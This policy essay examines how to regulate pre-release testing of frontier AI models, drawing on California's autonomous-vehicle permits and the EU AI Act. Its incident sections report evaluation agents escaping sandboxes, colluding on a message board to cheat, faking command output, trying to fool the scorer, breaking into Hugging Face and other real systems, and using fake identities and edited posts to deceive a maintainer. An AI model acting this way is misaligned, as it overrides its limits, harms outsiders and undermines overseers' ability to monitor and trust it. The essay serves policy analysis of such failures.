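# Regulating the testing of frontier AI models before release

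## What counts as testing, and what approval adds

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before offering one to customers, they test it, partly to learn whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or do other serious harm. Most AI rules take effect when the company releases the model. In the summer of 2026, though, several models broke into outside organisations' computers while testers were still measuring the models' abilities.

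Self-driving cars posed a similar problem a decade earlier. To learn how its car performs in traffic, a company has to drive it among people who never agreed to take part. Regulators responded by setting separate rules for testing, the period in which a company operates a system to learn how it behaves, and for general use. Whether this approach suits AI depends first on what counts as a test and what changes when a regulator has to approve one.

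### How developers test a frontier model

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that use tools to do things like run code or access the internet, and that work through many steps without a person directing each one. A common format in cybersecurity is capture-the-flag, in which the tester hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it.

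One attempt by a model at one task is a run, and an evaluation usually consists of many. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put seven models through 122 runs to compare two simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Developers work at a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs, counting only those in which a model could have obtained internet access.

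Developers confine an agent's actions to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep those actions from affecting outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions. They restrict what code the model can run and, for some tasks, cut off the internet. The isolation was not total, because agents often need to install ordinary software and OpenAI let them fetch it through an internal service connected to the internet.

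Developers release models with safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and restrictions they place around a model. One important safeguard is the classifier, a program that detects dangerous activity so that the developer can block it. Safety training, by contrast, changes the model itself so that it tends to decline harmful requests. A tester with the right access can switch a classifier off, but removing the safety training requires a different version of the model, which developers call "helpful-only". In the incidents that Anthropic reported, the models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but still had their safety training.

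Testers switch safeguards off because a filter hides what the model can do. If a model fails to break into a simulated network while its classifiers are running, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter stopped it. The difference matters because attackers may find a way around the filter. In its first statement on the July break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it ran an evaluation without its usual classifiers to estimate the models' maximal abilities. AISI also wanted a realistic test, so it left on the internet access that a capable human attacker would have. It described both choices as common practice. Developers use the results of such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs on release.

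A developer therefore constrains a new model least when the developer knows least about it. Anthropic says that testing without safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so the sandbox has to provide the protection that safeguards provide after release. OpenAI (2026), in a statement about tests by outside evaluators, pointed out that models in such configurations do not behave as they ordinarily do in public. This is a good reason not to read too much into a bad test result, but it also means that a released model's good record with customers is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in an evaluation.

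### California's three steps

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was regulating the testing of self-driving vehicles before frontier models existed in their present form. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a 2012 statute opened public roads to testing, and the DMV issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014, added driverless testing and deployment in 2018, and overhauled the rules in April 2026.

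In California, a company testing autonomous vehicles starts with a safety driver in the car. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* calls this person an "autonomous vehicle test driver". The driver sits in the driver's seat, holds the right licence, watches both the road and the system, and must be able to take over immediately. Next comes testing with nobody in the driver's seat. Only then can the company apply for deployment, which means offering the system to customers or the public for ordinary use. The DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), sets out this order and gives a minimum mileage for each phase.

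Every step needs its own permit. A test permit lets a company test, but the regulator can attach conditions to it and can restrict, suspend or revoke it. Much of the scheme refers to the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive, such as area, road type, speed and weather. Before testing on public roads, a company must try its vehicles under controlled conditions that simulate each intended domain as closely as practicable, and must reasonably conclude that they are safe to operate in that domain.

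Approval adds outside control to what a careful company might do anyway. Under the California DMV rules, before testing on public roads, a company must identify each test vehicle and its software version, show that it can pay up to $5 million in damages, and describe its case that the system is safe. Someone outside the company reviews the application and can refuse it. Once testing starts, the regulator can revoke the permit. Only companies with a deployment permit may charge passengers.

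Most companies that test self-driving cars in California never reach deployment. By the California State Assembly's count, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver in June 2026, six had received a permit to test without one, and one or two held a deployment permit. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. A regulator that oversaw only deployment would have had no authority over most of these companies.

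### Training, evaluation, internal use and release

People often use "testing" loosely for everything done to an AI model before its public release. The word covers at least three activities, and the differences between them affect who monitors each one.

Training changes the model. In reinforcement learning, a form of training now standard for agents, the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An evaluation may use the same kind of task in the same kind of sandbox, but it measures the model without changing it. Internal use, which researchers usually call internal deployment, means that the developer's own staff use the model for real work, such as writing the company's software or helping with AI research. Public release gives outside customers access. These four activities do not follow a strict sequence. Developers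 evaluate models partway through training, staff may use a model for months before customers see it, and evaluations continue after release.

OpenAI's supervision in July 2026 shows why it matters which activities count as testing. The company had systems that read its models' written reasoning and flagged signs of trouble. OpenAI later explained that these monitors covered many of its largest reinforcement-learning runs and a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents. They did not cover the evaluations from which the models broke out. But the relevant behaviour had first appeared during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. A permit scheme confined to evaluations would therefore have covered the unmonitored activity in July but missed the earliest warning signs.

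Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. They propose that companies disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safety measures apply and who is in charge. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use matters even if every released product is safe, because a company's private choices about how to speed up its research determine which models the public later gets, and how soon.

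The same paper objects to compliance rules designed around discrete product releases, because AI systems keep changing through use and modification. This is a problem for test permits too. California can ask which step a car has reached, but an AI model can be in training on Monday, under evaluation on Tuesday and writing company code by Friday, so its developer would have no single step to report.

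### Hard cases at the line

California's definitions for self-driving cars are useful here, partly because the state has changed one of them. California DMV defines testing as the operation of a vehicle on public roads by a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to assess, demonstrate and validate what it can do. Deployment used to depend in part on who was operating the vehicle, but the draft that California DMV (2025) published strikes out wording about operation by members of the public outside those groups. In the adopted version, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, deployment is any operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. A self-driving car on a California street is therefore either in an approved test or deployed, and it needs a permit in both cases.

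A developer's staff may use an unreleased model every day. The adopted wording suggests that this is deployment, because employees who are writing software with a model are not there to assess it. The struck wording would have suggested otherwise, since no member of the public operates the model. Usage in AI governance also leans towards calling it deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that most of the definitions it examined could extend "deploy" beyond public or commercial release, and that some expressly included internal use. Developers could rightly reply that they learn a great deal about a model from watching colleagues use it, which makes purpose a difficult criterion to apply. California avoids this difficulty by asking whether the company enrolled the activity in a testing programme beforehand. On balance, daily staff use looks like deployment, because its purpose is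 to get work done and the model may interact with real systems every time.

A released model that someone evaluates again with its safeguards off is harder to classify. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was already a public product when AISI tested it with its cyber classifiers disabled and the internet available. Judged by name, the model was past testing, but AISI noted that nobody could buy it in that configuration. The vehicle rules support judging by configuration. Under the California DMV rules, a company that wants to change the operating parameters of its deployment permit must first log more test miles on a test permit. Approval therefore covers a system only under stated conditions. By the same reasoning, a released model running without its classifiers is in testing again.

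Robotaxis can also carry passengers on a test permit. The California DMV lets members of the public summon a test vehicle, enter a destination and ride in it, provided that they pay no fee and the company receives no compensation for the ride. Payment is a convenient way to distinguish testing from commercial service, because an inspector can check it and the rule stops a company from running a business under the name of a test. But payment has almost nothing to do with danger, since the car poses the same risk to a pedestrian whether or not the passenger paid.

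California can draw such a line safely because its regulator protects pedestrians on both sides of it. An AI rule that starts at release gives no such protection during testing, so whether the rule applies depends on whether an activity is labeled testing or release.

### Public roads and private computers

Whether a test car needs permission depends on where it drives. The California DMV rules forbid self-driving operation on public roads, including streets, highways and public off-street car parks, except as the rules and the underlying statute permit. The prohibition doesn't cover private tracks, so a company can test cars there without a DMV test permit, even if they crash.

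AI evaluations have been treated like tests on a private track. The model works on computers that belong to the developer or its partners, against invented targets, so there are presumably no outsiders, meaning people and organisations exposed to a test who did not agree to take part. If no outsider can be harmed, a regulator has little reason to ask for an application. After its own incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that a test environment made up only of fictional scenarios may appear low-risk, and wrote that developers need to change how they think about such threats as models improve.

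Comparing a sandbox to a test track makes the sandbox seem more secure than it is in one respect. A test car is never given a task that involves getting past the fence, whereas a cybersecurity evaluation instructs an agent to find weaknesses in computer systems, and the sandbox is one. Some testers also deliberately provide a way out. AISI turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, which amounts to taking the car onto the road.

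Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents involved different failures. OpenAI's agents found a path out of containment, tests by Anthropic and Meta were accidentally connected to the internet, and AISI's test was connected intentionally. In Martin's view, the shared failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. That diagnosis suggests better supervision, which a developer could adopt without anyone's permission. California's rules for test cars suggest a stronger requirement, since a company cannot put a test car in traffic there merely by promising to watch it closely. It remains an open question whether an evaluation that can reach outsiders should be treated like a test on a private track, or whether someone other than the tester should have to approve it before the first run.

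## Evaluations in 2026 that broke into outside systems

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under evaluation had acted against people or companies outside the test. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Anthropic had relied on a contractor's test environment without verifying that it was sealed, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

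### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems that run the site while working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The technical report that OpenAI published in late August gives the fullest account of what the company knew and when.

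The trouble began in training on 8 May, when an agent in a sandbox without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. It tried to get out through the internal service that agents used to download ordinary software. The attempt failed, but within days other agents with similarly impossible tasks were using the service to leave one another notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the service for both purposes. Agents were still doing this in June.

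On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the software service. A security tool flagged unusual activity the next day. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their activity caused an outage of the service late on 4 July.

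This time OpenAI opened a security incident, discovered the break-in and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had found it ten days earlier.

Agents had regained internet access by 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material useful for their tasks, and on 10 July one of them found login credentials for the site that users had left exposed. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also used a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the attack. OpenAI later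 found that the agents had entered four accounts on other online services.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know whose agents were behind it. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but switched to a Chinese open-source model because Anthropic's refused much of the work on safety grounds. The attacking models had fewer restrictions than the commercial models available to the defenders.

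Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its internal systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed the match, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. By the time OpenAI made the connection, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

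OpenAI's alert therefore came eleven days after the agents regained internet access and six days after the intrusion ended. Forlini wrote that if OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them is in doubt. The timeline OpenAI later published is worse in one respect, because it shows that staff had investigated the same evaluation in June and let it continue.

### How OpenAI and outside investigators explained it

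OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew them off course. There is strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

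The word "rare" is harder to accept, because OpenAI's own review found that agents had earned rewards during training for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that both behaviors increased over the training runs behind the main model. This is the central complaint of the critique that OODA Loop republished in *What Happened*. The models built their message board during training, so OpenAI cannot blame an unusual cybersecurity test.

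Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

OpenAI also invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the extract published by beSpacific (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

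The investigators' account of the motive differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI first said that the models were after the test solutions. Greenblatt reports that the agents had worked out a general way to cheat within four hours, and then worried that the automatic scorer would disqualify them. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents faked the output of their own commands, though the examples the investigators saw were easily spotted tests. The agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

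METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's investigation. Outsiders have therefore examined why the agents attacked, but not why the staff let the run continue on 27 June. The public has only OpenAI's account of that decision, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

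### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It started on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. In six of the 141,006 runs it searched, Anthropic found that a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations and helps AI developers run them.

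The prompt in each run told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. It actually had live access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed. The model had permission to attack, and the prompts set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

Anthropic considers the case of Claude Opus 4.7 the most damaging. In four runs, the model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records.

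Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from, to get its fictional target to install it. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had installed it by then. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

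The environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, partway through the model's run. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses for a replacement and broke into another company's application.

The models responded differently from one another to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company existed but kept attacking it, in two of them because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated and never reconsidered. The research model eventually concluded that its target was a real company and stopped.

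In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had behaved best. Its researchers then replayed the research model many times from the point where it had recognised the company. It backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays, so the good outcome may have been luck.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident that its earlier search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and this had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The discovery brought the total number of runs involved to seven. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

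OpenAI, which like Anthropic was a client of Irregular, disclosed on 4 August that the same mistake had let some of its models hack a real target, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. A regulator that inspected only developers would not have inspected Irregular, where the mistake occurred.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI, a government tester, had a similar incident. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluators soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but agents had already been acting against outsiders for three days.

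AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 researched the people who maintain the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also contacted other people directly and sent some of them harmful files. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

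The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and only because people were vigilant.

AISI blamed several of its own decisions. Errors in some prompts made the task appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave third parties alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

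AISI had reasons to revisit it that week. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July. The first unsanctioned action in AISI's test came on 25 July.

iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers it builds into the generally available version. AISI's point that nobody could buy the models as it tested them is therefore less reassuring for Mythos 5 than it sounds.

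In October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran it again in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

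Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) describes the behaviour as overreach and dishonesty and reports that Anthropic judged it severe.

### The three cases compared

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
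|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI, on its own systems | Anthropic, in environments that Irregular built | AISI, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Was internet access intended? | No. Agents could only fetch software through an internal service, and they broke through it | No. A setup error left it open, and the prompts denied that it existed | Yes, so that agents could download tools |
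| Safeguards off | Classifiers, the usual product instructions and automatic review of risky actions; OpenAI also reduced the models' tendency to refuse | Classifiers and the usual monitoring; safety training stayed in place | The developers' cyber classifiers |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face first. OpenAI's alert came six days after the intrusion ended | Anthropic, searching old transcripts up to seven months later | AISI's security team, three days after the first action |
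| Who was harmed | Hugging Face, some of its users, a Modal customer and the holders of four accounts elsewhere | A company that lost data, a security firm, and other outside organisations | AISI found no real-world harm; agents tried to deceive a maintainer and others |

In each case, the tester failed to catch the agents before they reached outsiders. The outsiders' own security did most to limit the damage, though they did not know a test was happening. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its servers, PyPI removed the malicious package, and a maintainer read the code before accepting it. All three testers have since added monitoring that can interrupt a run.

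The intended level of internet access is a poor predictor of harm. OpenAI's agents did the most damage even though their sandbox was the most restrictive of the three, and AISI found the least damage despite giving its agents the most freedom. Luck and the number of agents probably explain much of the difference. But a regulator who asked only whether a test was meant to have internet access would have approved both OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations.

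### Operational failure or alignment failure

People who studied these incidents disagree about what kind of failure they were. Some consider them operational failures, in which the testers made mistakes with networks, prompts and monitoring, and the models did roughly what a hacking exercise requires. Others think the models were misaligned. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given.

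Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents within six weeks. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test). By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both kinds of failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

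Experiments on the Mythos 5 run led to the change. Researchers took each piece of evidence the model had encountered online and showed it, without the surrounding context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

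The researchers also edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing its package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route to publication only when the output included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet. If a mistaken belief had been the whole problem, weaker evidence should have changed its behaviour too.

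There is also good evidence for the operational reading. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. All three cases also involved broken or impossible tasks. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to end a faulty task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A small change to the instructions might therefore have prevented that break-in. But AISI reports that some of its agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so repairing the tasks would not have been enough.

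Whether newer models will behave better is also in dispute. In a simulated version of a faulty capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about such improvements, which could reflect better training or only a better ability to notice a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Progress also varies by developer, and in September AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

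The two readings are compatible, because a break-in takes both a model that will attack outsiders and a route to them, but they point to different remedies. A tester can check a network connection before a run begins, and an inspector can check it again. Nobody can yet check with similar confidence whether a model will refrain from such attacks, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. That is a reason for testing rules to start with containment under either reading. Containment also has limits. OpenAI's agents made a route out where OpenAI had intended none, and AISI's test needed internet access to be realistic.

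## Whether AI law covers a model still being tested

No law written for frontier AI clearly required OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI to keep their evaluations contained. The European Union's AI Act excludes most testing before release. California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, covers some of what a developer does with a model in private, but mostly lets the developer set its own standards. Since July, lawyers and officials have argued over whether the EU exclusion still applies after a model escapes, and American legislators have proposed new rules.

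### The EU's exclusion for testing

The AI Act regulates models and systems. A model is the trained program, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and a system is a product or tool that uses AI. A company places a model or system on the market by making it available in the EU for the first time. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a professional user for first use, or when the company itself starts using the system in the EU for its intended purpose.

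Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service. Developers must still obey other EU law while they test, and the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*, as amended in 2026).

Companies must still obey other law when they test a model. EU data protection law applies alongside the AI Act, so a company whose agent copies personal data during a test cannot use Article 2(8) as an excuse.

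Article 2(6) separately excludes models and systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. OpenAI might invoke this exclusion for the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, since the company never meant to release that model. But a company that studies a research model partly to improve its next product would struggle to meet the "sole purpose" test.

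Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the legislators had not foreseen agents escaping during tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

### Planned tests in the real world

The EU has something like California's test permit. Article 60 of the Act lets a company test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions before release, if a regulator approves. High-risk systems are those with sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as law enforcement and border control, and those in certain regulated products.

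artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out the procedure. The company writes a plan that covers the test's aims, methods, location, duration and monitoring, and the people it will involve. It submits the plan to the national authority that supervises products in the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law doesn't allow approval by silence. The company must usually register the test and have an office or legal representative in the EU. A test can last six months, and the company can extend it by six more if it gives notice. The Act's guarantees include asking participants for informed consent, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* shows.

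The 30-day rule favours the company, because an overworked authority can approve a test by doing nothing. But the company must still tell someone outside what it plans to do before testing starts. The AI Act did not require this of any of the testers in July.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now in force, amended the AI Act to widen this scheme. Article 60 previously covered only the listed uses, and now also covers AI in some regulated products. *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows member states to permit similar tests for a further group of products, including motor vehicles.

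The scheme still does not suit a cybersecurity evaluation of a general-purpose model. Such a model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. Article 60 is also written for tests in which the company knows who will take part and can ask them first. AISI could not have asked the maintainer its agents tried to deceive, because the agents chose their own target.

### Whether an escape counts as a real-world test

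The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not protect the developer of an escaped agent if the agent is undergoing "testing in real world conditions". Article 3(57) defines this as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system complies with the Act. Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting, but that meets only one part of the definition.

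OpenAI's agents meet the condition about location but almost none of the others. OpenAI did not intend them to attack Hugging Face, and it was measuring their hacking ability, not their compliance with EU law. The same is true of Anthropic's models, which reached the internet through a setup error.

AISI's testing comes closer to meeting the definition, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. But the agents' assigned targets were simulated networks, and AISI was not checking compliance with the Act either. AISI also would not have the duties of a provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and offers it under its own name, because it was testing other organisations' models.

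Under this definition, a company needs approval for a planned high-risk test among the public, but if its test reaches the public through carelessness, it can say that it was not conducting a real-world test. Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, objects to this kind of reading. He told MLex (2026) that the Act does not create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world.

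Uuk's position makes sense as policy, and EU courts consider a law's purpose as well as its wording. But a court would have to stretch the wording of Article 3(57) considerably to agree with Uuk, because the definition depends heavily on what the tester was trying to do.

If the court did so, the Commission could argue that a test that ignored the Act's conditions for real-world testing counts as placing a system on the market or putting it into service, because the definition exempts real-world tests provided that they meet those conditions. The Commission would still need to identify a duty that the developer had broken, and Article 60 regulates only high-risk systems. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models are more promising.

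### When a test includes a released model

Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI's agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. Much of the debate has wrongly assumed that all the models in these incidents were unreleased.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers testing "prior to" a model's being placed on the market. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, then on a plain reading the exclusion no longer applied to that model, and evaluating it again did not restore the exclusion.

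OpenAI could answer that the version under test was different, since it ran without its usual classifiers and OpenAI had made it less likely to refuse. Judging a system by its configuration makes sense when a regulator is deciding which tests to supervise. Here, though, it would help the developer by putting a public product back inside the exclusion whenever someone switched off its safeguards. Article 2(8) refers to models and systems and does not mention configurations, so the Commission has the better argument about the classifiers. The changes that reduced refusals are harder to assess, because a model that is modified enough becomes a new one, and Article 2(8) does not specify how much modification that takes.

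The Commission would also have to show what GPT-5.6 Sol itself did. A case limited to the released model might cover only a small part of the attack.

### Duties that begin before release

The Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. At least one of these duties begins before release. The European Commission says providers must notify it when they learn that they are developing such a model. Providers must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

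It is less clear when the duty to assess and reduce risks begins. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duties in Article 55, which include this one, apply once a model is on the market. On that reading, a company could train a model, evaluate it and use it internally for months without having to send the Commission much more than a notification. But a developer can't wait until release to assess a model's dangers. It learns about them through evaluations like ExploitGym, which Article 2(8) appears to exclude from the law until the model is released.

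The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, and most of the relevant providers have signed it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Code uses the term "near misses", which the Act does not. Signatories must fully reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. They must also use information about such events to identify new risks.

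These commitments could apply to a failed test even if Article 55 does not yet apply to the model involved. A signatory's safety framework governs how the company manages risk in general, so an escape by an unreleased model is good evidence that the framework needs changing. But the Code would require the company to review its own rules after the escape, without giving anyone outside the company a chance to object before the test.

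OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. It told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, about the Hugging Face incident, and also filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. In doing so, OpenAI did not concede that the Act covers testing, since the Code states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

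The companies might also have a defence based on timing. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Even if OpenAI breached a duty that month, it could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that ended before the enforcement powers began.

### The Commission's inquiries

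The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reported that more than 30 companies received them. The AI Office also asked providers of the most capable models about Article 55.

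In the week of the first requests, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission was demanding information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She gave more detail in October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

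On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to the two companies to October, but Virkkunen's description also fits the August round.

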